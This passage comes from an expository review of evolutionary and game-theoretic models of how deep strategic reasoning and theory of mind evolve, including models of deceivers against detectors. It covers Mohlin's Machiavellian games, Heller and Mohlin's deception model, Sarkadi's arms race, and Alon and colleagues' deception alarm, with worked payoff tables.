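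Mohlin proved in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (2009, the working-paper version of a 2012 article) that this happens in every hawk–dove game if players can't see one another's level. No population in which everyone reasons at the same level is stable. From any starting mixture that includes every level, selection leads to the same overall proportion of hawks, though several different mixtures of levels can produce that proportion.

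In a coordination game, where two players gain by making the same choice, depth matters even less. Level 1 picks the best reply to random play. Level 2 expects that choice and matches it, as does every higher level. Level 0 dies out, and the other levels keep the relative shares they started with.

### A contest that rewards depth

Mohlin also looked for games that fit the growth argument. He quotes Emil Menzel's 1974 account of two chimpanzees, in which each move made a slightly more devious reply worthwhile. Belle, who was low-ranking, knew where an experimenter had hidden food, but Rock took it from her whenever she uncovered it. She began to sit on the food until Rock left, and he learned to push her aside and search there. She then stopped further and further from the food, and he searched a wider area.

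Mohlin calls games with this structure Machiavellian games. One example is the traveler's dilemma, in which two travelers each claim an amount from 0 to 7. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower amount, but the lower claimant gets a bonus of 1.75 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 1.75. The best reply to any definite claim above zero is therefore to claim one less.

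A level-1 player does best against random claims by claiming 4. If each deeper player expects opponents to be one level below it, level 2 claims 3, level 3 claims 2, level 4 claims 1 and level 5 claims 0. Mohlin proved that in games of this kind, selection removes every level too shallow to reach the equilibrium, provided the initial population includes deep enough players.

But nobody can claim less than zero, so a level-500 player makes the same claim as a level-5 player and earns the same, and selection favors neither. The winners also end up with less, since two level-5 players receive nothing, while two level-1 players would have received 4 each.

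### Being right without being clever

Replicator dynamics respond only to payoffs, which depend on what players do and not on how they decide. A player who works out the right choice earns the same as one who makes it by instinct, or less if working it out takes any energy.

According to *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024), Dale Stahl concluded in *Evolution of Smartₙ Players* (1993) that being right is as good as being smart. As Mohlin describes Stahl's model, everyone plays the same game repeatedly. Each "smart₀" player is born with one fixed strategy, while smarter players know how common each type is and can work out what less smart players will do. Stahl found that in a wide range of circumstances, smarter players can't drive out the smart₀ players who happen to have the right strategy.

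In the traveler's dilemma, a player who makes the right claim without reasoning about others can even do better than the deepest reasoners. Suppose the deepest players in a population are at level 4. They claim 1 and earn 1 from one another. A newcomer who always claims 0 earns 1.75 from each of them, and players like this take over. But whether they spread depends on when the newcomer arrives. If the deepest players are still at level 2, they claim 3 and earn 3 from one another, so a newcomer who earns 1.75 can't spread.

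Players who choose at random can also survive. Mohlin gives an example with these payoffs to the row player:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose C. But B is the best reply to random play, so level-1 players choose it. Deeper players also choose B as long as most of the players they consider are at level 0. B players earn nothing against each other, while a random player earns 1.67 on average against a B player. Random players therefore spread when they are rare, and the population can settle with 15 in every 19 players choosing at random.

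This result relies on the same blind spot as the hawk–dove result. In the population behind this result, a player who knew how everyone really behaved would choose C and earn 2.47, compared with 2.11 for B. When Mohlin adds players with this knowledge, the random players no longer survive. In the hawk–dove game, mixtures of levels remain possible even with such players, because all choices earn the same once a third of the population are hawks.

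A shallow player can also benefit from being recognized as shallow. Suppose players in the traveler's dilemma can tell when an opponent reasons less deeply than they do, and two players of equal depth play the equilibrium. A level-1 player claims 4 against a level-2 player, who recognizes the lower level and claims 3. The level-1 player gets 1.25 and the level-2 player gets 4.75. But two level-2 players both claim 0 and get nothing. In a population of almost all level-2 players, a level-1 newcomer therefore earns more than they do. Mohlin found that when levels are partly visible in this way, every level above 0 can survive in some versions of the traveler's dilemma.

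Mohlin left the effort of thinking out of his analysis, and including it would only strengthen the case for shallow players. He also analyzed each kind of game separately, so he didn't prove his conclusion that a realistic mixture of games would produce mostly shallow players, though it is plausible.

### Selection among agents that learn

The players in these models don't learn about a particular opponent during play. Devaine and colleagues studied players who do by applying replicator dynamics to their *k*-ToM agents, which update their beliefs about an opponent after every move. They paired levels 0 to 4 in all 25 combinations, had each pair play 512 rounds of hide and seek and 512 rounds of a coordination game, and repeated each simulation 500 times to average out chance.

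In hide and seek, the deeper agent won on average in every pairing of unequal levels. When Devaine and colleagues put the average payoffs into the replicator equation, level 0 died out first, then levels 1, 2 and 3, leaving only level 4. This happened from every starting mixture they tried.

But the simulations went no deeper than level 4. They found no ceiling among these five levels, and they don't show whether level 5 would beat level 4 or level 50 would beat level 49.

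A deeper agent also won less as the gap between it and its opponent grew, which suggests diminishing returns. A 1-ToM agent has the right model of a level-0 opponent from the start, while a 4-ToM agent first has to work out which of four levels it is facing. It must infer more from the same 512 moves, so its predictions are less accurate. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost, which arises even though thinking uses no energy in their model.

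In a population of identical level-4 agents, everyone averages zero in hide and seek, and a player who tosses a coin would do just as well. If deep reasoning used even a little energy, coin tossers could therefore spread once the shallower agents had gone. Devaine and colleagues added players who follow the equilibrium strategy, and these never lasted, but deeper reasoning carried no penalty in those simulations.

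In the coordination game, the "battle of the sexes", each player prefers a different choice, but both lose if their choices don't match. Deeper reasoning helped much less here. Two level-0 agents failed to coordinate, and so did two level-1 agents. Level-1 agents with deeper partners, who could predict them and adapt, got the best results. Above level 2, extra depth made no difference.

Two level-2 agents coordinated well because they misjudged each other's level. Neither could recognize the other as an equal, so one came to believe that its partner was at level 0, and the other that its partner was at level 1. They then behaved like a level-1 agent paired with a level-2 agent, and such pairs coordinate well.

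Selection in this game quickly removed level 0 and brought level 1 to about a third of the population. Level 2 then slowly replaced levels 3 and 4, and its share approached the remaining two thirds.

Devaine and colleagues also mixed the two games. If a share ω of encounters is cooperative, an agent's average payoff is

ω × (payoff in the coordination game) + (1 − ω) × (payoff in hide and seek)

Once ω passed a threshold, most of the surviving population was below level 4. The threshold was lower when the agents played more rounds, and with enough rounds most mixtures of the two games led to a population of levels 1 and 2. Devaine and colleagues conclude that level 2 is the most likely upper bound on human depth of reasoning. That conclusion depends on enough of our ancestors' encounters having been cooperative, an assumption the model can't establish. It also depends on the choice of games.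 In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, agents at every level defect, so depth makes no difference.

They compare their result with the levels that Camerer and colleagues estimated from people's choices, which also peak around levels 1 and 2. The match is only rough, because about a fifth of people in those estimates were at level 0, which dies out in the simulations, and the two scales define level 0 differently.

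### Reasoning with mistakes

Errors in the reasoning itself can also limit its depth. Lenaerts and colleagues studied this with the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take most of a growing pot. In their four-step version, the pot starts at 0.5 and doubles each time a player passes. Whoever takes it gets 80%, and the other player gets the rest. If nobody takes it, the pot doubles once more and 80% goes to the player who moved first.

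A simple comparison shows why waiting is hard to sustain. Suppose each player has a step from which they take the pot at the first opportunity, and everyone plays both roles equally often. The table gives the row player's average payoff:

| | Opponent takes from step 3 | Opponent takes from step 2 | Opponent takes from step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes from step 3** | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| **Takes from step 2** | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
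| **Takes from step 1** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Players who take the pot from step 2 onward can spread among those who wait for step 3, because they earn 1.20 while the others earn 1.00. Players who take it from step 1 can then spread among them. The average payoff falls from 1.00 to 0.25, and no player can earn more by being the only one to wait. Perfectly rational players would also take the pot immediately, but in experiments most games end between a third and two thirds of the way through.

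Lenaerts and colleagues gave each simulated player an initial belief about when others will take the pot and a number of reasoning steps. A player with no reasoning steps acts directly on the belief. A deeper player imagines an opponent with the same belief and one fewer reasoning step, and may decide to take the pot earlier. At each reasoning step, the answer has a probability ε of being one step too early or too late. A population of 500 players evolved by copying successful strategies more often than unsuccessful ones.

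When mistakes were rare (ε at most 0.06), the unraveling in the table still happened, and players who took the pot at once won. Above about 0.12, selection favored players who started by expecting nobody to take the pot, reasoned back three levels, and took it about halfway through. These players were too optimistic about others, but their reasoning corrected much of the error before they acted. As in Stahl's model, they could do well without being right about everyone else.

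With the parameter values that best matched human behavior, including an ε of 0.19, level 2 was the most common depth of reasoning, and levels above 3 were rare. These simulations imposed no penalty for deeper reasoning. In a six-step version, players above level 3 almost disappeared, although the model allowed levels up to 6.

The evidence that level 2 is favored is weaker than the evidence that depth is limited. Lenaerts and colleagues chose the error rate and the strength of selection to fit the experiments, so the match with human behavior is not an independent test. They also tried two other ways for players to reason back from their beliefs, and with these the best fit to the same data had mostly level-0 and level-1 players. When the pot stayed the same size throughout, level 0 dominated. None of the fitted versions favored the deepest level available.

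### When the games keep changing

Players can succeed by luck in Stahl's model because the game never changes. If it did, a player born with the right strategy for one game might have the wrong one for the next.

When two groups of vervet monkeys fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and everyone scatters. Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, point out that the caller may understand that the others fear leopards and exploit this, or it may once have given the call by accident during a fight, found that it worked, and repeated it. In either case, the monkey would do equally well in the next fight of the same kind, but only a monkey that understands what the others fear could use that knowledge in a new situation.

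In their model, new situations keep arriving. In the simplest version, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then chooses between the two outcomes on that side. Each player knows how much they value each outcome, but not how much the other player does. Suppose the first player values the left outcomes at 4 and 1, and the right outcomes at 3 and 2. Left is better for her if the second player prefers the first left outcome to the second, and right is better otherwise.

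A naive player who has never seen this exact game can rely only on her own payoffs. If the second player is equally likely to prefer either outcome on the left, the naive player chooses wrongly half the time, whichever side she picks. A sophisticated player may have seen people in the second role choose between those two outcomes in an earlier game, and can use that to predict what the second player will do.

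This is an advantage because there are far fewer pairs of outcomes than possible games. With *M* outcomes, each new outcome creates fewer than *M* new pairs to learn about, but there are *M*⁴ ways to fill the four places in the game. Suppose players meet about *M*^α times before the next outcome arrives, so a larger α means slower change. By then, they have played at most about *M*^(α+1) games in total.

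If *M* is 100 and α is 2, there are 10,000 games before the next outcome arrives and about 100 new pairs to learn, so sophisticated players can learn nearly all the preferences they need. But over their whole history, the players have seen at most a million of the 100 million possible games, so at least 99% are still new to naive players.

Robalino and Robson proved that in this version of the model, sophisticated players who also choose the best action given everyone's preferences eventually take over if α is between 1 and 3. They do so even if sophistication slightly lowers their payoff in every game. If α is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to keep up. If α is above 3, naive players have time to learn most games individually, and they could win if sophistication lowers payoffs even slightly.

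They present this as an answer to Stahl. For any particular sequence of games, some naive strategy would have made the right choice every time, but nobody could identify it without knowing which games were coming. Any naive strategy fixed beforehand keeps making mistakes in a positive share of new games.

The model also removes an important reason to deceive. Each role has a large population, and players meet at random, so one player's choices have almost no effect on what others learn about the preferences in that role. With only one player in each role, someone might choose against her own preferences to mislead the others. Models with explicit deceivers allow for this possibility.

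People seem to learn others' preferences in the way this argument requires. In *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"*, Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) had students play 90 rounds of two-stage games, randomly re-paired each round. The games used changing combinations of outcomes from a fixed set. First movers knew only their own payoffs, but they became significantly better at using second movers' preferences. They showed no significant learning of particular games. First movers who reported fewer behaviors associated with autism on two questionnaires tended to learn faster, which Kimbrough and colleagues take as evidence that the task measures theory of mind as psychologists understand it.

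### A first level and further levels

The sophisticated players in Robalino and Robson's model still have to learn about each new outcome separately. Qi and Vul object that these players can't adapt immediately to a completely new game. Qi and Vul's level-1 agents can, because they estimate the opponent's concern for the other player, which applies to any outcome.

They tested these level-1 agents in a tournament with tit-for-tat and level-0 agents. Level-0 agents know their own goals but expect an opponent to choose at random. The level-0 and level-1 agents came in selfish, generous and spiteful versions. Each pair played 100 rounds, and selection then acted on a population that started with equal shares of all seven types.

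| Games | Outcome of selection |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs | Tit-for-tat dominates |
| Symmetric games of many kinds | About 70% selfish level 0, 30% selfish level 1 |
| Two-player, two-choice games of any kind | Selfish level 1 dominates |

Some variety was enough to defeat tit-for-tat but did not make theory of mind the better strategy. In the symmetric games, selfish level-1 agents predicted level-0 opponents well but did worse against other level-1 agents, whom they mistook for level 0. Qi and Vul started the evolutionary simulation from only one mixture of types and say a thorough analysis would need others.

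Theory of mind can also help agents work together. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that infers whether others are like itself and cooperates with those that are. In their evolutionary simulations, this led cooperation to emerge.

All of this evidence concerns the value of having a theory of mind at all, not the value of adding levels to it. An agent that learns what an opponent wants can predict instead of guessing. A second level helps only if the opponent is also making predictions, and the agent then has to work out how the opponent makes them. The information demands in Devaine and colleagues' simulations suggest that this becomes harder with each level.

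The length of the game can also limit how many levels of reasoning are useful, because a player who has considered everyone who moves later has nobody left to reason about. In the three-stage version of Robalino and Robson's model, the first player learns the second player's preferences partly by assuming that the second already knows the third's. A fourth stage would add another assumption of this kind.

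Qi and Vul stopped at level 1, expecting deeper agents to gain little for the extra computation. Robalino and Robson compared players who learn preferences with players who don't, but did not vary how deeply the sophisticated players reason. So neither model shows whether a changing supply of games would favor level 2 over level 1, or level 10 over level 9.

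## The contest between deceivers and detectors

An extra level of reasoning is most likely to be worth having if opponents keep adding levels too. Several models test this by letting deception and detection evolve or adapt against each other. In most, the contest ends at a low level or cycles.

### When the cleverer player always deceives

Heller and Mohlin's model gives deceivers a large advantage. Each player inherits a preference and a cognitive level, which is a whole number. The outcomes a player prefers may differ from those that help the player reproduce. Players meet at random to play a game, and a player's fitness is the payoff from the game minus a penalty that rises with the player's level.

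In the 2015 draft, Heller and Mohlin assume that whenever two players of different levels meet, the higher-level player sees the other's preferences and can make him believe anything about what she will do. The lower-level player then chooses his best reply to that false belief. Players of the same level see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium based on them.

Heller and Mohlin proved that in games without coincidental ties between payoffs, every stable population plays efficiently, meaning that each pair of players chooses the actions with the highest total payoff. This holds even though one more level is enough to deceive everyone below, which might suggest that levels would keep rising endlessly.

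The stag hunt shows how the proof works. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and it takes both of them to catch a stag. These are the payoffs to the row player:

| | Opponent hunts stag | Opponent hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose everyone hunts hare and earns 2. A few newcomers arrive with the same cognitive level but slightly different preferences. They hunt hare with the residents and stag with one another. They can do this because players of the same level see each other's preferences. If newcomers make up 5% of the population, they earn 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.1 on average, while residents still earn 2, so the newcomers spread. The economist Arthur Robson described this "secret handshake" in 1990.

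Heller and Mohlin apply the argument first to players at the highest level, because nobody can deceive them, and then to players at lower levels. Newcomers at a lower level must not give cleverer players new ways to exploit them, so Heller and Mohlin give these newcomers almost the same preferences as the residents they replace.

Members of each type might still play efficiently with one another but badly with the other type. Such a mixture is unstable, because if one type became slightly more common by chance, its members would meet their own kind more often, earn more and become more common still.

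Once everyone hunts stag, deception is useless. Suppose the residents are all at level 1 and prefer to hunt stag whatever they expect others to do. A level-2 newcomer can make them believe anything she likes, but she can't change what they do. Her own best reply is also to hunt stag. She earns 4 like everyone else, but her extra level lowers her net payoff and brings her no benefit.

This works whenever the efficient action is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who switched alone would do worse. Heller and Mohlin proved that a population can then be stable at the lowest cognitive level. If the second level adds a small enough burden, every stable population is of this kind. The residents are easy to fool, but they are safe because their choice doesn't depend on what they believe.

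The result changes if the efficient action is not an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players get the highest total payoff by cooperating, but each gains by defecting. If reaching level 2 lowers a player's payoff by less than that gain, a level-2 player can enter a population of cooperators, convince them that she will cooperate, and defect. Other populations aren't stable either, because they don't play efficiently. This fits sense (b) of unlimited growth but not necessarily sense (c), because the population may return to level 1 repeatedly. Heller and Mohlin look for stable populations and don't follow what happens when there are none.

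They also tried the opposite assumption, that players of the same level can't see each other's preferences. The secret handshake then fails, and a population that always hunts hare can be stable. Such a population can still be stable at level 1, because committed hare hunters are as hard to manipulate as committed stag hunters. The claim that stable populations are efficient therefore depends on equals being able to see each other's preferences, but a population can be stable at the lowest level under either assumption.

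### When deception sometimes fails

In the version published in 2019, Heller and Mohlin relax the assumption that deception always works. A higher-level player deceives a lower-level one with some probability, and otherwise both players see each other's preferences.

This makes cooperation easier to sustain. Let *k*ₙ be the cost of level *n*, and let *q*ₙ be the probability that a player at that level deceives a level-1 player. Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the smallest value of

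*k*ₙ / *q*ₙ

over all the levels above 1. They consider games without ties in which players have an action that keeps an opponent below the efficient payoff, so that residents can punish newcomers whose intentions they see. In such games, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if a player would gain less by departing from it than the effective cost of deception.

For example, suppose two cooperators earn 3 each and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4, so the gain from defecting is 1. Being at level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 0.3. If a level-2 player deceives cooperators half the time, she gains 0.5 on average, which is more than the 0.3 she loses, so cooperation isn't stable. If she succeeds only a fifth of the time, she gains 0.2 on average, which is less than she loses. The ratio *k*₂/*q*₂ is then 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, which is more than the gain of 1. If no higher level has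 a ratio below 1, cooperation is stable, even though a successful deception would still be profitable.

The draft assumes the special case in which *q*ₙ is always 1. A population can then be safe only if the disadvantage of the second level outweighs the gain from defecting. In the published model, it can also be safe because deception often fails.

### A mixture of levels in rock-paper-scissors

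These results don't apply to rock-paper-scissors because every pair of choices has the same total payoff. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so no outcome is more efficient than another and players gain nothing from a secret handshake. When players of different levels meet, the higher-level player convinces the other to play rock and then plays paper. Players of the same level choose at random.

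Suppose each level costs 0.8 more than the one below. The population can then settle as follows:

| Level | Share | Average winnings | Cost of level | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 60% | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

A level-4 newcomer would beat everyone and win 1 per game, but her level would subtract 2.4, leaving her with −1.4. Winning is only 2 better than losing, so no level that subtracts more than 2 can survive.

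The players would all be better off at level 1, where each would average 0. That population isn't stable, because a level-2 newcomer would win every game and keep 0.2 after the deduction for her level. So cleverness increases at first, which leaves everyone worse off, and then stops increasing.

Even this limited growth depends on an assumption that favors deceivers. A player who is indifferent between several actions has to take whichever one the deceiver prefers, so he can't defend himself against a cleverer opponent by choosing at random. If a level-1 player could do this, he would average 0 against any opponent with nothing deducted, so he would do better than everyone in the table.

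Heller and Mohlin found another mixture of levels in a hawk–dove game whose players can base their preferences on the opponent's type. Players at the same level cooperate, while those at higher levels exploit those at lower ones. This mixture is stable only if the exploiter gains more than the victim loses, and the stakes again limit the highest level players can reach.

In all these games, one number measures both how well a player deceives and how well they avoid being deceived. Heller and Mohlin assume the two skills are perfectly correlated and leave other possibilities to later research. Models with separate deceivers and detectors drop this assumption.

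### The return on detecting

The simplest defense against lies is to disbelieve them. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) models senders who evolve to lie or tell the truth and receivers who evolve to believe or disbelieve them. When lies help the sender at the receiver's expense, most senders end up lying and most receivers end up disbelieving them. The shares of each rise and fall before settling at values that depend on the payoffs. Neither side has to reason about the other for the population to reach this equilibrium.

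Identifying particular cheats takes more effort. Physics Today's *The cost and benefit of deception* describes simulations with up to 36 million players on a grid. Some players cooperate unless they detect a defector, and some defectors give up some of their payoff to avoid detection. In one run, cooperators first replaced ordinary defectors and then lost ground to the deceptive ones. Surprisingly, deception sometimes became more effective when defectors had to give up more for it.

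In McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers could destroy the cooperation they depended on. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, asked whether active detectors could restore cooperation. They treat shared knowledge as a public good, which benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute. Five agents at a time, drawn from a population of 100, can each contribute 1 unit, and the total is tripled and divided equally among the five. With four contributors, everyone receives 3 × 4/5 = 2.4 units. A contributor is left with a gain of 1.4, before any deduction for punishing cheats, while a free-rider keeps the full 2.4.

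Punishers can fine agents who openly contribute nothing. A deceiver also contributes nothing but looks like a contributor, so ordinary punishers leave her alone. Deceiving lowers her payoff by an amount that depends on the mental effort it takes, the risk that she gives herself away, and her skill at communicating.

Interrogators detect deceivers. They lose 0.5 from their payoff for checking other agents and another 0.5 for punishing a deceiver, who loses 0.8. They also contribute to the public good and receive part of an enforcement charge on cooperators. Some agents interrogate others and also punish open free-riders. The simulations run for 100,000 iterations, during which agents tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs and occasionally try another at random.

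Sarkadi and colleagues found that cooperation can recover if institutions investigate and regulate both open free-riding and deception, case by case and without central control. Detection can therefore protect the honest exchange that deceivers would otherwise destroy. But the model holds the interrogators' skill fixed, so it can't show whether deceivers and detectors would make each other cleverer.

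### One level above the deceiver

Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) adds depth of reasoning to the contest by giving deceivers and investigators different levels of theory of mind. Its Evolutionary Deception Game produces a cycle of dominance in which investigators must be one level above deceivers to dominate them. Higher levels affect the two sides differently, and population size and how agents learn from one another also influence which strategies dominate.

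Sarkadi calls this cycle an arms race. It supports the third premise of the growth argument for at least one step, because a deceiver who reaches the investigators' level escapes their control and gives them a reason to go one level higher. But a rule about who dominates whom doesn't determine whether a whole population moves to higher levels.

Suppose level-2 investigators have become common because they beat level-1 deceivers. If level-2 deceivers then appear, investigators need level 3, and the contest moves to higher levels. But the investigators might drive out all the deceivers first. If investigating takes effort, honest agents who don't investigate will then do better and replace the investigators. Once nobody is checking, a level-1 deceiver can succeed again, and the cycle repeats without reaching a higher level.

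The same rule can therefore produce either a steady climb to higher levels or a repeating cycle. The outcome depends on how often deeper deceivers appear, how many resources each level requires, and whether investigators survive when there is little to investigate. A simulation with a highest level can't climb forever. To find evidence of unlimited growth, a modeler would have to allow more levels and see the typical level continue to rise. A cycle of dominance alone isn't enough.

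### Truth-tellers and investigators in a network

A contest between deceivers and detectors can continue indefinitely even if nobody gets any cleverer. In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) simulate 900 agents with three strategies. Deceivers try to create false beliefs. Truth-tellers are honest but don't check what others say. Investigators are honest and pay to check. With the values used in most of the simulations, the row player's payoffs are:

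| | Meets deceiver | Meets truth-teller | Meets investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver** | 0 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| **Truth-teller** | −0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Investigator** | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

These numbers measure advantage over the other player. A truth-teller therefore scores 0.25 against an investigator, because checking lowers only the investigator's payoff.

Deceivers do well among truth-tellers, investigators do well among deceivers, and truth-tellers do well among investigators. All three do equally well only when the population is 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators. The simulated populations cycled among the three strategies without settling. The model has no levels of reasoning, so the cycle can't lead to deeper reasoning. In the main simulations, the cycle continued partly because of occasional random changes of strategy. Without these changes, one strategy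 usually took over the whole population eventually.

Raising the cost of deception doesn't necessarily reduce it. The table sets this cost at 0.40. With the other values unchanged, the cycle exists at any cost between 0.25 and 0.50, and the balance point always has 50% deceivers. At a higher cost, deceivers gain less from truth-tellers, so fewer investigators are needed to keep deceivers from spreading, and truth-tellers replace some of the investigators.

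Song and colleagues tested whether artificial agents could make such a population more honest. They programmed some agents to always tell the truth or always investigate, and let the rest copy more successful strategies. They compared a square grid, a population in which everyone interacts with everyone, and a "scale-free" network, in which a few agents have many connections and most have few.

Permanent truth-tellers made matters worse over a wide range, because they gave deceivers victims who never learned. Permanent investigators reduced deception and increased truth-telling among the other agents. In each case, the largest effect occurred before the number of permanent agents reached its maximum:

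| Population | Permanent truth-tellers | Highest share of deceivers | Permanent investigators | Highest share of truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free network | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

The payoffs explain the fully connected case. At first, permanent truth-tellers only replace ordinary ones. Once they exceed 30% of the population, deceivers always earn more than investigators, so the investigators die out. With nobody checking, every agent who is free to change strategy does best by deceiving. Once permanent investigators exceed 20%, truth-tellers always earn more than deceivers, so the deceivers die out and every free agent does best by telling the truth.

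This raises a doubt about the decline after the peak. Song and colleagues describe their percentages as shares of the free agents, but 70% and 80% are exactly the shares of the whole population left free when 30% or 20% of agents are permanent. The figures may therefore mean that all the free agents were deceiving, or all were telling the truth, and that the share later fell only because fewer agents were free. This can't fully explain the results for the other two networks, where the peak comes well before the free agents all behave alike.

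Song and colleagues also found that an "exposure penalty" for deceivers doesn't stabilize truth-telling. In their formula, however, the penalty shrinks a deceiver's loss whenever deceiving costs more than investigating. With the payoffs above, a penalty of 0.4 raises a deceiver's payoff against an investigator from −0.15 to −0.09. The finding is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if exposure hurt deceivers more.

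The investigators in this model are also perfectly reliable. A 1% share of investigators would probably have less effect if they sometimes missed deceivers or accused honest agents. The contrast between the two kinds of permanent agent is more convincing because it follows directly from who gains when agents meet, and deceivers can easily exploit honest agents who check nothing, however many there are.

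### Detecting deception without understanding it

Investigators in Sarkadi's 2023 game need to reason more deeply than deceivers. Alon and colleagues (2024) propose a defense for an agent who reasons less deeply. Their model, ℵ-IPOMDP, adds an alarm to interactive POMDPs, in which agents plan around one another's beliefs.

Such an agent has no model of a deceiver that reasons more deeply than it does, but it can still notice that the opponent doesn't behave like any kind of player it knows.

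Alon and colleagues test the idea in an ultimatum game with twelve rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver some of 1 unit of money, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

The receiver knows about two kinds of simple sender. Some make offers at random, and others start low and offer more after a refusal, up to a limit. He should refuse low offers from a sender who might improve them, but accept anything from a random sender, because refusing won't change what that sender offers later.

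A deeper sender exploits this by pretending to be random. She opens with a fairly high offer, which a sender who starts low would be unlikely to make. Once the receiver decides she is random, she makes much lower offers, and he keeps accepting them. Bayes' rule doesn't help him, because a random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with probability 1/11. One offer of 0.5 followed by eleven offers of 0.1 is therefore as likely as any other sequence of twelve. In the simulations without an alarm, the deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

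One of the alarm's two parts checks whether the offers are typical of each known kind of sender. For each kind, the program simulates many sequences of offers and compresses them with gzip, a standard file-compression tool. Repetitive sequences compress unusually well, so eleven offers of 0.1 in a row look suspicious even though that sequence is as probable as any other.

The other part checks the receiver's total earnings. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so the receiver should earn about 6 over twelve rounds. The deceptive sequence above earns him 1.6, about four standard deviations below that.

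For the rest of the game, the receiver rules out any kind of sender that fails either check. If no kinds remain, he abandons his model of the sender and refuses all further offers. Refusing hurts him too, but it can still protect him. A deceptive sender can simulate his reasoning, so she knows what would make him refuse and has a reason to avoid it.

In the simulations, deceivers still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and give away more. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The deceiver eventually repeated herself too often and set off the alarm, which ended the exchange.

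Alon and colleagues report similar findings for a repeated zero-sum game in which only one player knows which of two payoff tables applies. In this game, an agent whose alarm goes off switches to the strategy that guarantees its security level, which is safer than refusing all offers.

These results weaken the case for an arms race in depth. If a shallow agent can check simple statistics to limit what a deceiver gains, it has less reason to add levels, and the deceiver gets less from the levels she already has. The deceiver still has an advantage, because she can learn exactly how much she can take without triggering the alarm. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

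The alarm also has to catch deceivers without reacting to harmless opponents. Strict settings often made the receiver reject a sender who was in fact random. A receiver who had a false alarm in round 4 would lose the remaining eight offers, worth about 4 units on average. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, and none was best against every sender. Some ended the exchange so early that the receiver earned less than half as much against a deceiver as he would have with no alarm.

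The agent can't tell from an alarm why its expectations failed. The opponent may be deceiving it, but she may also have made a mistake or been unexpectedly generous, or the agent may have started with the wrong assumptions about her. Alon and colleagues suggest that an overactive alarm could produce something like paranoia in an agent that doesn't reason deeply about others. They also suggest that an alarmed agent could reason more deeply instead of punishing the opponent, but warn that this could lead to an arms race that consumes a lot of resources.

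Deterrence also requires a deceiver who cares about her own payoff. Song and colleagues argue that deceivers who are willing to take a loss to harm the victim probably cannot be deterred. In the ultimatum game, a sender who only wanted the receiver to earn as little as possible would have no reason to fear an alarm that leaves them both with nothing.

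## Models of evolving brains and the primate evidence

In the contests between deceivers and detectors, modelers defined the higher levels and their abilities in advance. A few researchers have instead let the brain evolve. In their models, genes determine how much an individual can learn or remember, a bigger brain usually carries a penalty, and the simulation runs until growth stops or it reaches its time limit. These models come closest to testing sense (c) of unlimited growth, in which capability itself keeps rising.

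### Learning tricks to win mates

Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, simulated populations of 50 to 150 individuals in which males compete for mates using strategies they invent or learn from others. Genes set a male's learning ability, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast he learns a strategy, and his cerebral capacity, the number of strategies his brain can hold. Females carry the same genes but don't compete.

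Each strategy has a strength and a complexity, both between 0 and 1. Stronger strategies tend to be more complex, and complex ones take longer to learn. A male's total strength *m* is the sum of the strengths of all the strategies he knows. He beats a rival whose total is *m*′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(*m* − *m*′)))

Only the difference between the two males matters, as in the purest kind of contest described at the start, so strategies they both know cancel out. New strategies have an average strength of about 0.5, so a male who knows one more average strategy than each of his rivals wins 56% of his contests. In the default version, a male who wins every contest mates ten times as often as one who wins 50%, and winning 56% rather than 50% raises a male's mating rate by nearly half.

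Both traits make a child less likely to survive to adulthood. If *a* is learning ability, *c* is capacity and *c*ₘₐₓ is the largest capacity the program allows,

survival = exp{−½[(*a*/2)² + (*c*/(2*c*ₘₐₓ))²]}

By default, *c*ₘₐₓ is 32, each trait depends on 16 genes, the environment supports about 100 individuals, and the correlation between strength and complexity in new strategies is 0.5. All individuals start with no learning ability, no capacity and no strategies. Gavrilets and Vose ran 40 simulations of roughly 30,000 generations for each of 243 combinations of settings.

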